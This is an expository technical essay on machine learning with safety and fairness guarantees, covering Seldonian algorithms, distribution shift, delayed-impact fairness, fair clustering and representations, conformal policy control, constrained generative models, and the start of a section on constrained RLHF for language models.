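The Seldonian framework defines NSF ("No Solution Found") as acceptable by setting g(NSF) to zero or less. An algorithm that always returns NSF is therefore Seldonian, as Thomas and colleagues point out. The guarantee does not cover usefulness, so a user should also ask how often an algorithm returns a solution from a realistic amount of data.

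In practice, NSF means that whatever was happening before continues. This is safe in the diabetes example because the constraint requires a new policy to cause no more low blood sugar than the physician's, and keeping the physician's policy meets that requirement.

A fixed limit is different, because current practice may already break it. Suppose a hospital currently misses 8% of malignant tumours and wants a classifier that misses at most 5%. A developer produces one that misses 3%, and tests it on 100 malignant tumours with δ at 5%. The exact calculation allows at most one miss, and the classifier has a 19% chance of doing that well. About four times out of five, the algorithm returns NSF and the hospital goes on missing 8%. The failure probability δ limits only the chance of releasing a bad model, not the chance of rejecting a good one.

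Some decisions have no current practice to fall back on. A school system that has to allocate places by a deadline needs some rule, and Thomas and colleagues accept that their framework may not work in such cases. Chittepu and colleagues leave the decision to the practitioner, who may go back to the base language model. If no one has tested that model, it may not meet the limit on harm either.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives direct evidence that keeping the existing system can be unsafe. The study applied 24 checks to 432 sets of three programs, each made up of the program in use and two proposed edits to it. In 25 sets, none of the three passed. The program in use was unsafe in 14 of those sets and otherwise incorrect in the other 11. Going back to the original program, from before any of the edits, gave a correct program every time. The 14 unsafe cases came from only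 three lines of descent, so they are not independent, but they show that a fallback needs to pass the same checks as the candidates it replaces.

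## Do the promises hold in tests, and when the data change?

The failure probability of a Seldonian algorithm is how often it would fail over many datasets, so a test has to run the algorithm many times and count the failures. Thomas and colleagues tested regression, classification and reinforcement learning algorithms in their 2019 paper. The regression and classification tests use the records of 43,303 students at a university in Brazil, and the reinforcement learning test uses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

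### Predicting students' grades

The regression test is a real version of the résumé example. The program predicts a student's average grade over the first three semesters from the student's marks in nine entrance exams, on a scale where an A is 4, a B is 3 and a fail is 0. Thomas and colleagues limited the gap between the mean errors for women and men to 0.05, with a failure probability of 5%. They compared their method with least squares, a small neural network and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They also tried fixed penalties on the gap.

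| Method | Mean error for women minus mean error for men |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Fixed penalty, coefficient 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Fixed penalty, coefficient 1 | −0.04 |
| Seldonian | 0.03 |
| Seldonian with a penalty of 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Seldonian with a penalty of 1 | 0.01 |

The three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The gap between the two errors was more than a quarter of the distance between a B and an A. Neural networks and random forests can fit curves that least squares cannot, but they produced almost the same gap. We would expect this from the résumé example, since a more flexible model doesn't make noisy exam marks more informative.

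The smaller penalty hardly changed the gap, and the larger one brought it within the limit. But Thomas and colleagues conclude from the spread of the results that the gap would still exceed the limit more than 5% of the time with the larger penalty. The Seldonian versions met the limit but had a slightly higher squared error.

Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's grade using a model trained on all the other students. This took 43,303 runs, and the Seldonian algorithms never returned NSF. But any two of the training sets share all but one of their students, so the runs are close to a single test repeated and cannot show how often the algorithms would fail on fresh data.

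The simulated résumé problem can be used to test the guarantee, because a computer can generate new applicants without limit. Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials at each sample size, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap. The version that uses a t-test kept its failure rate below 5%, but needed around 10,000 applicants before it returned a line more often than not. The version that uses Hoeffding's inequality never broke the limit, but needed around 300,000. For the students they used only the t-test version, so the guarantee there is approximate.

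### Five definitions of fairness

In the classification test, the program predicts whether a student's average grade will be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues repeated the test with five definitions of fairness from the research literature:

| Definition | What it compares between women and men | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to do well | Lower share at least 80% of the higher |
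| Demographic parity | Share predicted to do well | Difference of 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of strong students wrongly predicted to do badly | Difference of 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Share of weak students wrongly predicted to do well | Difference of 0.2 |
| Equalised odds | Both of these error rates | Tolerance of 0.35 |

They ran 250 trials for each definition and training-set size. In each trial they chose students at random from the records for training, then measured the classifier's fairness on a larger group drawn from the remaining students. With δ at 5%, the Seldonian classifiers broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and size. Standard classifiers, which are trained only for accuracy, typically broke it regardless of training-set size.

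Thomas and colleagues also tested two methods designed for fairness. Fairlearn implements the reductions approach, which retrains a classifier on reweighted examples. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between a student's sex and the classifier's predictions, which is easier than limiting disparate impact directly. Each method produced classifiers that were unfair under at least one definition of fairness.

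Some of those failures were to be expected. Fairness Constraints addresses only disparate impact, and Thomas and colleagues set Fairlearn to enforce equalised odds even when measuring disparate impact, equal opportunity or predictive equality. Both methods also often broke the limits they were designed for when the training set was small, which is more informative.

The Seldonian algorithms could return NSF, which counts as fair, whereas the other methods always returned a classifier. A low failure rate on a small training set may therefore only mean that the algorithm rarely returned a classifier. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy and the share of runs with a solution were low in some cases. With enough data, their algorithms consistently returned solutions and were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

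A fairer comparison would give every method a safety test. Thomas and colleagues suggest something close to this, a Seldonian algorithm that uses Fairlearn as a component and rejects any classifier it predicts will be too unfair. Prinster and colleagues object that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that somebody else has already trained. The algorithm's safety test could still reject such a model, but could not make it more cautious.

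The limits in this experiment are also loose. A classifier that misses 30% of the strong male students and 49% of the strong female students meets the limit for equal opportunity. Thomas and colleagues chose the limits for illustration, and stricter ones would require more data.

### Insulin for a simulated patient

The policy in this test is a calculator that works out each dose of insulin with the formula

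dose = (blood sugar − 108) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

where 108 is the target blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre, and CF and CR are two settings that have to suit the individual. Suppose the patient's blood sugar is 158 and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF at 12.5 and CR at 10, which is close to ideal for this patient, the dose is 10 units. With CF at 10 and CR at 8.5 it is about 12 units, and those settings often cause dangerously low blood sugar.

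Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical tests of such treatments. They assumed that a physician had proposed a range for each setting, 10 to 15 for CF and 8.5 to 11 for CR. On each simulated day, the patient eats three meals of random size at random times and uses a pair of settings drawn at random from these ranges. The algorithm then chooses among 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area.

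The reward is minus the average squared distance from the target over the day, with low readings weighted twice as heavily as high ones equally far away. The baseline algorithm estimates the expected reward for each of the 27 ranges and picks the range with the highest estimate. It uses importance sampling, which reweights past records according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. Here, that essentially means averaging the rewards from days when the settings happened to fall within the narrower range.

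The Seldonian algorithm makes the same estimates but first discards any range unless it is confident that low blood sugar would not become more prevalent. There are only 27 candidates, so it tests them all on the same records and divides δ among the comparisons, rather than holding out data for a safety test.

In 200 trials at each amount of data, the Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. Its failure rate was therefore below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence, by the exact calculation for rare harms. It sometimes returned a new policy after a month of data and always did after about 180 days. The baseline always returned a new policy, and with little data that policy often made low blood sugar more common.

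The baseline's reward penalised low blood sugar, but the baseline still failed because it had too little data. After 50 days, about 12 days fall within each of the narrower ranges, and results vary greatly from day to day, so the range with the best average may have done well by chance. Thomas and colleagues point out that a heavier penalty would not solve this, because with little data the baseline sometimes chose policies that were worse even by its own reward.

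The baseline's failure rate fell to about 5% after roughly 75 days, around the time the Seldonian algorithm began returning solutions frequently, so the guarantee added little waiting time. An ordinary algorithm would also have been safe enough from then on, but a doctor would have had no way to know when that point had come.

The requirement was not very demanding, because the new policy only had to do at least as well as settings drawn at random from a range that included dangerous ones. The guarantee also did not cover the data collection period, when the patient used dangerous settings on some days. Some variation in settings is unavoidable, since the algorithm cannot evaluate settings that nobody has tried. Thomas and colleagues report that the approach also worked for the simulator's other nine adults.

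The people who designed the method ran all three tests as proofs of principle. The regression and classification algorithms use linear models with nine exam marks as inputs, and the insulin policy has two settings. These results don't show whether a large neural network would pass a safety test often enough to be useful.

### When the mix of cases changes

In the classification test, the training and test students came from the same records. A real university would train on past applicants and use the program on future ones, who may differ. A safety test estimates the average harm in the population that supplied the data, so its upper bound on that harm may not hold for a different population.

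Suppose a spam filter junks 0.05% of genuine personal emails and 0.4% of genuine newsletters. If a tenth of genuine emails are newsletters and the rest are personal, the overall rate is 0.085%, within a limit of 0.1%. If the share of newsletters grows to three tenths, the rate rises to 0.155%, above the limit, even though the filter treats each email as it did before. A larger test before the change would only have measured the 0.085% more precisely.

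*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) uses US income data to show that a classifier trained on a state's 2014 data can become less accurate on 2018 data, while the difference between groups in its rate of positive predictions grows. The paper also derives limits on how much a fairness violation can grow when the data distribution shifts, but to use them, one has to know a bound on the size of the shift.

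Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, extended the safety test to cases like that of the newsletters. Their method, Shifty, assumes that the proportions of certain types of case may change but that the cases within each type stay the same. The user states either the new proportions or a range for each. Shifty then weights every held-out case by

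share of its type in use / share of its type in the test data

If newsletters rise from 10% to 30% of email, each newsletter counts three times and each personal email 0.78 times. The weighted harm rate is 0.155%, so the test can reject the filter before the change happens. If the user knows only that newsletters will make up between 5% and 30% of email, Shifty uses the proportion that gives the highest upper bound on the harm rate.

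Weighting makes the estimate noisier. In this example, most of the harm falls on newsletters but few of the held-out emails are newsletters, so Shifty would need about two and a half times as many test emails as it would if they were drawn from the new mix. A user who has no idea of the future proportions must allow for any mix, so the filter has to meet the limit for each type of email separately.

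Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Brazilian student data and on US census records from 1994. In the census test, the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraints required fairness between Black and white people, while the proportions of men and women changed. Models from earlier methods sometimes broke the constraints after the change, but Shifty's did not. Shifty rarely returned NSF, and Giguere and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when it had enough data.

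Giguere and colleagues created the changes by resampling the records so that their assumption held exactly. This is a sensible way to check the method, since any failure must then come from the algorithm, but it doesn't measure how often real changes fit the assumption. For example, if a university begins to recruit from poorer schools, the proportion of each race among its applicants may change, but so may how well prepared applicants of the same race are. The weights correct only for the change in proportions. They warn that the guarantee may fail if the assumption is wrong or the actual proportions fall outside the user's range.

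Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated these experiments as outsiders, using about 80 hours of computing. Their results supported the claim that Shifty reliably keeps its models fair, but they could not verify that it does so without losing accuracy. They used the original code and data, so they would have reproduced any flaw in either. They also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the original paper.

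Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, define a predictor as fair if its predictions remain stable when the mix of groups changes. Suppose a lender approves 40% of group A and 60% of group B. If ten percentage points of the applicants shift from A to B, the overall approval rate rises by two points. Dividing the rise by the shift gives 0.2, which is also the difference between the groups' approval rates, so limiting either the sensitivity to the mix or the difference between groups limits the other. Their guarantees hold over a range of group proportions without knowledge of which will occur. Like Shifty's, they are for changes in the mix of groups.

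### When the decisions change people's lives

A model's decisions can also change the population. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studied this in a model of lending, in which a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. It found that a bank can satisfy a fairness constraint and still leave the group the constraint was meant to protect worse off.

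For example, suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of applicants. In that group, 20% of people have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. In the majority, 60% have a 90% chance and the rest have a 50% chance. The bank gains 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so without a constraint it lends only to people with a 90% chance. The average score in the disadvantaged group then rises by 7 points.

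Now suppose the bank must satisfy demographic parity by lending to the same share of each group. Its most profitable choice is to lend to 60% of both, because the majority is much larger. In the disadvantaged group, the extra loans go to people with a 50% chance of repaying, who lose 25 points on average. The group's average score now falls by 3 points, although the bank meets the constraint exactly.

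Liu and colleagues prove that requiring equal lending rates or equal opportunity can make the disadvantaged group's scores improve, stagnate or decline. Under a mild assumption, a bank that maximises profit without these constraints never causes a decline. But their model assumes that refusing a loan does not affect the applicant's score, so it counts the harm of refusal only as a growing difference between groups. They also find that the constraints cause decline in fewer circumstances if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

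One response is to put the later outcome into the constraint. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, do this with an algorithm called ELF. It needs records of past decisions and of what happened to people afterwards, such as their savings rate two years after applying for a loan. The constraint function is

g(θ) = τ − average later outcome in the group under the new model

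where τ is a floor, for instance the group's average outcome under the old model. ELF estimates the new average by importance sampling. If the old model approved applicants of a certain kind half the time and the new one would approve 80% of them, each recorded approval counts 1.6 times and each refusal 0.4 times. A safety test then decides whether to return the new model.

This works only if the old model sometimes made each decision that the new one might make. A bank that has always refused a certain kind of applicant has no record of how such applicants fare with a loan. Weber and colleagues also assume that a decision affects a person in the same way whichever model made it. That assumption could fail if, for example, a new model approved so many loans that house prices rose for everyone.

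ELF was tested on records of young people in the US foster care system. The classifier predicted whether someone would have a full-time job after leaving care. Two constraints, each with a δ of 10%, required that later outcomes for white and for Black youths be no worse than under the old classifier. In 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned a classifier that broke either constraint. Standard classifiers and methods that enforce ordinary fairness definitions always broke at least the constraint for Black youths.

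ELF returned no classifier with fewer than 1,000 records, but with 4,096 it returned one in 91% of trials. At 1,000 records its classifiers were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the competing methods, though the gap shrank with more data.

The later outcomes in this test were artificial. In the main experiment, Weber and colleagues computed each one as 0.9 times the classifier's prediction plus a small random amount that depended on race. A group's average outcome therefore falls exactly when the classifier makes fewer positive predictions for that group. ELF was not given this formula and had to learn the relationship from data, but the relationship was much simpler than most of those between a decision and someone's life years later. The competing methods had no information about later outcomes, so their failures are not surprising. When Weber and colleagues weakened the link between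 predictions and outcomes, ELF still never returned an unfair classifier, but it returned solutions less often.

Protecting long-term outcomes also requires old data. Weber and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the world has not changed between when the data were collected and when the classifier is used. A bank that wants to protect borrowers' finances ten years ahead has to learn from loans made at least ten years ago. Shifty's weights could help if the mix of applicants were all that had changed since then, but not if the same loan now affected the same kind of person differently.

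### Rare disasters and adversaries

Even if the data don't change, a limit on average harm can let the worst outcomes become more common. The insulin experiment measures low blood sugar by the square of its distance below 108. An hour at 40 therefore counts about as much as three hours at 70, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia. A policy that removed four hours at 70 and added an hour at 40 would improve the score, though most doctors would object. A user can give extreme outcomes more weight, but this makes the average harder to estimate.

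With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin is proportional to the worst possible harm. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot limits its average harm per trip and counts a fatal collision as 1,000 times as bad as a damaged parcel. The margin is then 1,000 times as wide as it would be if a damaged parcel were the worst possible harm, and the owner needs a million times as many test trips for the same margin.

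A t-test is too lenient here, as it is with other rare harms. If the robot causes a fatal collision on one trip in 100,000, a test of 10,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no fatal collisions, and the robot may then pass easily.

The number of cases can also be misleading when one event affects many of them. As evidence about defaults in a recession, 10,000 loans from two prosperous years are closer to two independent observations than to 10,000, and neither year included a recession.

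Adversaries cause a different problem, because they choose their cases after seeing how the model behaves. Suppose a spam filter misses 1% of spam, and every message it misses has its text inside a picture. Once spammers notice, they can send only picture messages, and the filter will miss them all. Users who search for prompts that defeat a language model's safety training do much the same. Shifty could allow for the change if its user let the share of picture messages range up to 100%, but the user would have to recognise that weakness before the spammers did.

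An adversary can sometimes succeed with a familiar type of case. Tiny changes to the pixels made Chamon and colleagues' ordinary photograph classifier fail, and no random sample of unaltered photographs, however large, would have revealed this weakness. Protection against an adversary requires a limit that holds for every input the adversary could choose, such as the cap that the output layer places on an insulin dose.

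## How do constraints apply to unlabelled data and to models that generate designs?

Most of the constraints so far limit errors, such as false alarms or a gap between two groups' mean errors. An algorithm can measure errors only if its data include the right answers. Without them, the constraint function g has to measure something else, such as the structure the algorithm finds in the data, what people could later do with its output, or, for a model that generates designs, the designs themselves.

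### Balanced clusters

Clustering divides a set of points into groups of similar points, called clusters, each with a centre. One common objective, k-median, is to choose k clusters that minimise the total distance from the points to their centres. Another, k-center, minimises the largest of these distances.

Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, give each point one of two colours, which stand for two groups of people. They define the balance of a cluster as

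balance = min(red points / blue points, blue points / red points)

A cluster with equal numbers of each colour has a balance of 1, and a cluster with only one colour has a balance of 0. The balance of a clustering is that of its least balanced cluster. If a user wants a balance of at least t, the constraint function is g = t − balance.

For example, suppose a town wants to open two schools along a road. Three red children live at kilometres 0, 1 and 2, and three blue children at kilometres 10, 11 and 12. Each school will stand next to one of the children's homes, and the town wants to minimise the total distance to school.

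| Required balance | One school | The other school | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At km 1, for children from 0, 1 and 2 | At km 11, for children from 10, 11 and 12 | 4 km |
| 1/2 | At km 1, for children from 0, 1 and 10 | At km 11, for children from 2, 11 and 12 | 20 km |
| 1 | At km 2, for children from 2 and 10 | At km 1, for children from 0, 1, 11 and 12 | 30 km |

With a required balance of 1/2, the child at kilometre 10 travels nine kilometres to school even though the other school is one kilometre away. Ordinary clustering algorithms assign each point to its nearest centre, so they cannot produce this solution.

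Chierichetti and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping the points into small balanced sets, which they call fairlets, before clustering. If the required balance is 1, their program pairs each red point with a blue one, keeping the distances within pairs as small as possible. It then runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on one point from each pair and puts the other point in the same cluster. A cluster made of balanced pairs is balanced, so the result meets the constraint whatever the ordinary algorithm does. For a required balance of 1/2, a fairlet can also have two points of one colour and one of the other.

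With a required balance of 1, the shortcut keeps the largest distance to at most three times that of the best balanced clustering, and the total distance to at most about 3.73 times the best. Finding the best fairlets is NP-hard when the required balance is 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

Chierichetti and colleagues tested the method on samples of 600 to 1,000 records from diabetes patients, bank customers and a US census. They required a balance of at least 0.5 between men and women or, for the bank, between married and unmarried customers. They ran both objectives on each dataset, and in four of the six cases the ordinary algorithm produced at least one cluster containing only one group once the number of clusters was large enough. The balanced clusterings had larger distances between records and their cluster centres, and adding clusters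 eventually stopped reducing those distances. Likewise, a third school in the town would not reduce the 30 kilometres if every school had to have equal numbers of red and blue children.

Later work made the method faster and more general. *On the cost of essentially fair clusterings* (2018) extends fairlets to lower and upper limits on each group's share of a cluster. *Scalable Fair Clustering* (2019) finds fairlets for the k-median objective in time roughly proportional to the number of points. *Fair Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) applies the balance requirement at every level of a tree of nested clusters.

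A balance constraint on a fixed set of points needs no failure probability, because the program can count the colours in each cluster. If the town later uses the same school zones for new families, the six original children are only a sample, so balance among them does not guarantee balance among the new children.

Whether balance is desirable depends on what the clusters are for. A town may want mixed schools, but if researchers cluster patients to discover types of disease, and one type mostly affects women, a balance requirement could make the program split that type up or merge it with another. Chierichetti and colleagues were thinking partly of programs that use a person's cluster as an input to later predictions. In that case the concern is the predictions, and designers can limit those instead.

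### A limit on every later use

A representation is a list of numbers that summarises a case, such as a few dozen numbers in place of a full medical record. One organisation can train a representation model and pass its output to others, who use it for predictions the first organisation may know nothing about. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) set a limit on all those predictions in advance.

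Their measure of unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions, which is zero under demographic parity. A representation model is ε-fair if this difference is at most ε for every later task and every model that anyone could train on the representation. The constraint function is therefore

g(φ) = (largest difference that any later model could produce) − ε

where φ stands for the parameters of the representation model.

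Nobody can test every later model, but testing the worst one is enough. If a yes-or-no model has very different rates of "yes" for women and men, its output is also a good guess of a person's sex, whatever its designer meant it to predict. The worst model is therefore an adversary trained to guess the group from the representation. Suppose the best possible adversary labels 58% of women and 50% of men as women. The difference is 0.08, so no lender or employer who uses only this representation can approve women and men at rates more than eight percentage points apart. If the groups are equally large, this adversary is right only 54% of the time, so a limit of 0.08 means removing almost everything that reveals a person's sex.

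Luo and colleagues' algorithm, FRG, follows the Seldonian pattern. It trains a candidate with a Lagrange multiplier and updates an adversary during training. For the safety test, it trains the adversary on the finished candidate, then applies that adversary to held-out data. If the candidate fails, FRG returns No Solution Found (NSF) and does not try a second candidate on the same data.

The researchers tested FRG on US census data, Californian income data and health insurance records. They set the failure probability δ at 10% and trained every method 20 times on different random samples. The limits ran from 0.04 to 0.16 for differences between men and women in the census data, and from 0.16 to 0.48 for differences by marital status in the Californian data. FRG kept within the limit in at least 90% of trials and returned a solution in at least 90%. Each of the six other methods either broke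 the limit in at least 10% of trials or gave less accurate predictions. Several of them met the limit on the validation data used to choose settings, then broke it on new data.

Twenty trials are few for a claim about a 10% failure rate, since even a method that never failed in them could have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The results agree across three datasets and several limits, which makes them more convincing than any single set of trials.

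More seriously, the proof assumes the best possible adversary, whereas FRG has to train one. If the trained adversary finds a difference of 0.06 but misses a subtle pattern, a better model could later use that pattern to produce a difference of 0.2. Luo and colleagues considered mathematical bounds that need no adversary, but found them typically too loose to be practical. They also use a t-test, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian in Thomas and colleagues' terms.

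The constraint can also rule out accurate predictions. If 30% of men and 10% of women have an illness, the rates at which a perfect test gives men and women positive results differ by 0.2. A representation that limits this difference to 0.08 cannot support that test, even though the test would diagnose everyone correctly. The organisation that trains the representation has to accept this loss for tasks it doesn't yet know about.

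### Staying close to a safe model

A generative model produces new outputs, such as text, images or protein designs. Its developer may want designs that score well on some property, under the constraint that few of them are impossible to make. Testing is difficult because a model trained to find better designs will propose designs unlike any in the existing records. This is a distribution shift, but the developer causes it and can calculate its size.

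Prinster and colleagues use that fact in conformal policy control, which treats a generative model as a policy whose actions are its designs. The developer needs a safe policy, which is one whose harm rate is already within the limit α, and an optimised policy that somebody has trained to score better. For each design, the likelihood ratio is the probability that the optimised policy proposes it divided by the probability that the safe policy does. The method puts a cap, β, on this ratio:

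new probability ∝ min(optimised probability, β × safe probability)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Here is an example with four designs, of which D is impossible to make and so scores nothing:

| Design | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 2 |
| C | 15% | 30% | 2 | 5 |
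| D | 5% | 50% | 10 | 0 |

A cap of 0.2 gives the safe policy and a cap of 10 gives the optimised one. Caps in between give mixtures:

| Cap β | Share of impossible designs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 1.85 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 2.63 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 3.00 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 2.88 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.80 |

If the limit is 20%, the highest permissible cap is 2.5. A real developer does not know in advance which designs are impossible, so the method uses importance sampling to estimate the harm rate from designs that the safe policy has already proposed. With a cap of 2, the capped policy proposes D 16.7% of the time and the safe policy proposes it 5% of the time, so each recorded D counts 3.3 times.

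As in standard conformal risk control, the method adds one imaginary case with the worst possible harm, here with the largest possible weight. It then raises the cap from the safe end and stops just before the weighted harm rate exceeds α. With 100 recorded designs in exactly the safe policy's proportions, it would stop just below 2.1 instead of at 2.5, which leaves a margin for the small sample.

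The last step is to draw designs from the capped policy. A real model has too many possible designs to list and rescale their probabilities, so the method uses rejection sampling. The optimised policy generates a design, and the program always keeps it if its likelihood ratio is no higher than the cap. Otherwise, the program keeps it with a probability equal to the cap divided by the ratio. With a cap of 2, it keeps every A, B and C but only one D in five. This test requires only the design's probabilities under the optimised and safe policies. When the cap is low, it is more efficient to draw designs from the safe policy and use a corresponding rule.

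### How the guarantee differs from a Seldonian one

Conformal policy control limits harm on average over possible sets of calibration data, as standard conformal risk control does, whereas a Seldonian algorithm limits the chance of returning a solution that breaks the constraint. The bound on the average harm is slightly above α. If harm is measured from 0 to 1 and α is below a half, it is

average harm ≤ α + (1 − α) × instability

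where instability is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. With α at 20% and an instability of 5%, the bound is 24%.

Conformal policy control can also make a risky model more cautious, whereas a safety test can only reject it. If no higher cap is acceptable, the developer keeps the safe policy, so the method never returns NSF. But this requires a safe policy, which the hospital that already misses more malignant tumours than its limit allows does not have.

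Prinster and colleagues argue that this assumption is less demanding than it seems, because any existing policy qualifies if its risk is at most α, and a developer who knows little can choose a high α. That makes the method usable, but a high limit offers little protection. The exact weights also require too much computation to calculate after several rounds of training, so the experiments use approximations that the theorem does not cover.

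### What the experiments found

Prinster and colleagues' medical experiment tests only part of the method, an extension of conformal risk control to harms that can rise as a setting becomes more cautious. They used answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gave to about 4,850 medical questions. Another model split each answer into claims, and a program deleted claims whose confidence score was below a threshold. The constraint limited the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share. For example, if one of three claims is false and the program deletes a true one, the share rises from a third to a half.

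The experiments covered 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, with 25 random splits of the data. On average, the share of false claims stayed within each limit. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo itself judged which claims were false by comparing them with reference answers, so the result depends on how accurate those judgements were.

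The second experiment was on active learning, in which a program chooses which records to measure next. The data covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The program started with 48 records and chose ten more, favouring those with the most uncertain predictions. Prinster and colleagues made unusual records more likely to be infeasible and limited the rate of infeasible choices to 20%. The method kept to this limit while reducing the prediction error, and the error was sometimes lower than without the limit. The researchers had made the measurements of infeasible records noisier, which may explain some of that advantage.

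The biomolecular experiment used artificial puzzles that imitate protein design. Each design is a sequence of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. It scores well if it contains certain patterns, and is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols. The safe policy was a small language model with 14 million parameters, trained on successful changes from an earlier search of about 100,000 sequences. The researchers then trained it for 20 rounds to prefer higher-scoring designs.

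Without control, over 80% of the designs soon became infeasible. The developer could control the infeasibility rate through α, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit. This is probably because fewer attempts were wasted, as in the four-design example, where a cap of 2 beats no cap. The result is evidence that a constraint can help a search, but only for loose limits, under which more than half the designs could still be infeasible. An infeasible design here wastes one attempt. If it could injure someone, a developer would need a much lower limit and might have to accept worse designs.

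Another experiment compared the method with a standard constrained search on a two-dimensional puzzle with a limit of 40%. The standard search exceeded the limit at all three settings, while the method stayed well below it and found solutions that were about as good or better.

### Constrained training of diffusion models

Diffusion models and the closely related flow models start from random noise and turn it into an image or a molecule in many small steps. They learn to do this from examples, but training on valid examples does not ensure valid output. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) found that standard diffusion models rarely met constraints that all their training data met.

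Gutjahr, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Flow Optimization via Sequential Fine-Tuning for Molecular Design*, adjust a trained model to generate molecules with a higher reward, such as stronger binding to a target. The adjusted model must stay close to the original, and the average of some cost, such as toxicity, must be at most B. They reject a fixed penalty for much the same reasons as Ramirez and colleagues, and add that the reward is often an estimate. Optimizing the model too strongly for that estimate may lead it to generate invalid molecules with misleadingly high scores.

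Their method uses the augmented Lagrangian. In each round, it trains the model on the reward minus a penalty, which for a molecule x with cost c(x) is

(ρ/2) × max(0, c(x) − B + λ/ρ)²

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the limit B is 3, ρ is 2 and λ starts at zero. A molecule with a cost of 5 then loses 4 points. If the average cost after the first round is 4, or 1 over the limit, λ rises to 2. The same molecule now loses 9 points, and one exactly at the limit loses 1. If the violation does not shrink fast enough, the method also raises ρ.

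Gutjahr and colleagues report that their method consistently increased reward and largely satisfied the constraint, in simple illustrative problems and in a molecular design task involving quantum mechanical properties. They prove that it meets the constraint even if each round of training is only approximately optimal. Their proof that it finds the highest reward needs more idealised assumptions. The penalty applies to each molecule that scores badly on the constrained property, even when the average is within the limit, so it may be stricter than the constraint.

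If a program can calculate the constrained property, a developer can generate thousands of molecules and measure the property's average very precisely without collecting new data. But if the program only predicts toxicity, the constraint limits predicted toxicity. A model trained to lower that prediction may generate molecules that the predictor wrongly rates as harmless, and generating more of them will not reveal the mistake.

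A limit on the average also allows some bad molecules. Other methods apply the constraint to every output, either during training or during generation. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (Kurtz and Davydov, 2026) applies it during generation, mainly for robotics and control. The method updates a multiplier alongside each sample as it develops from noise, which steers the sample towards the permitted region without retraining the model. The program must be able to evaluate the constraint as it generates. If a developer can find out only in the laboratory whether a cell can make a protein, they have to work from records of past designs, as in conformal policy control.

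## How are language models held to a constraint?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, then tune it to act as an assistant. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the user's prompt is the situation and the answer is the action. A limit on harmful answers can therefore take much the same form as the limit on low blood sugar in the insulin experiment. But no instrument measures the harm in text, so researchers usually train another model to estimate it.

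### Why one reward is not enough

Tuning usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted chance that people prefer A is

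1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to the supervised model, because the answers get worse if training maximises the score alone.

People want answers that are both helpful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but far more harmful. If raters must pick the better answer overall, each decides how much helpfulness makes up for the harm, and the reward model learns a blend of their decisions.

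The blend works like a fixed penalty. If harm lowers an answer's score by four points, a harmful answer that is five points more helpful than a harmless one still scores higher, and training makes such answers more common. A reward that weights harm very heavily has the opposite problem, because a model can avoid nearly all harm by refusing every request.

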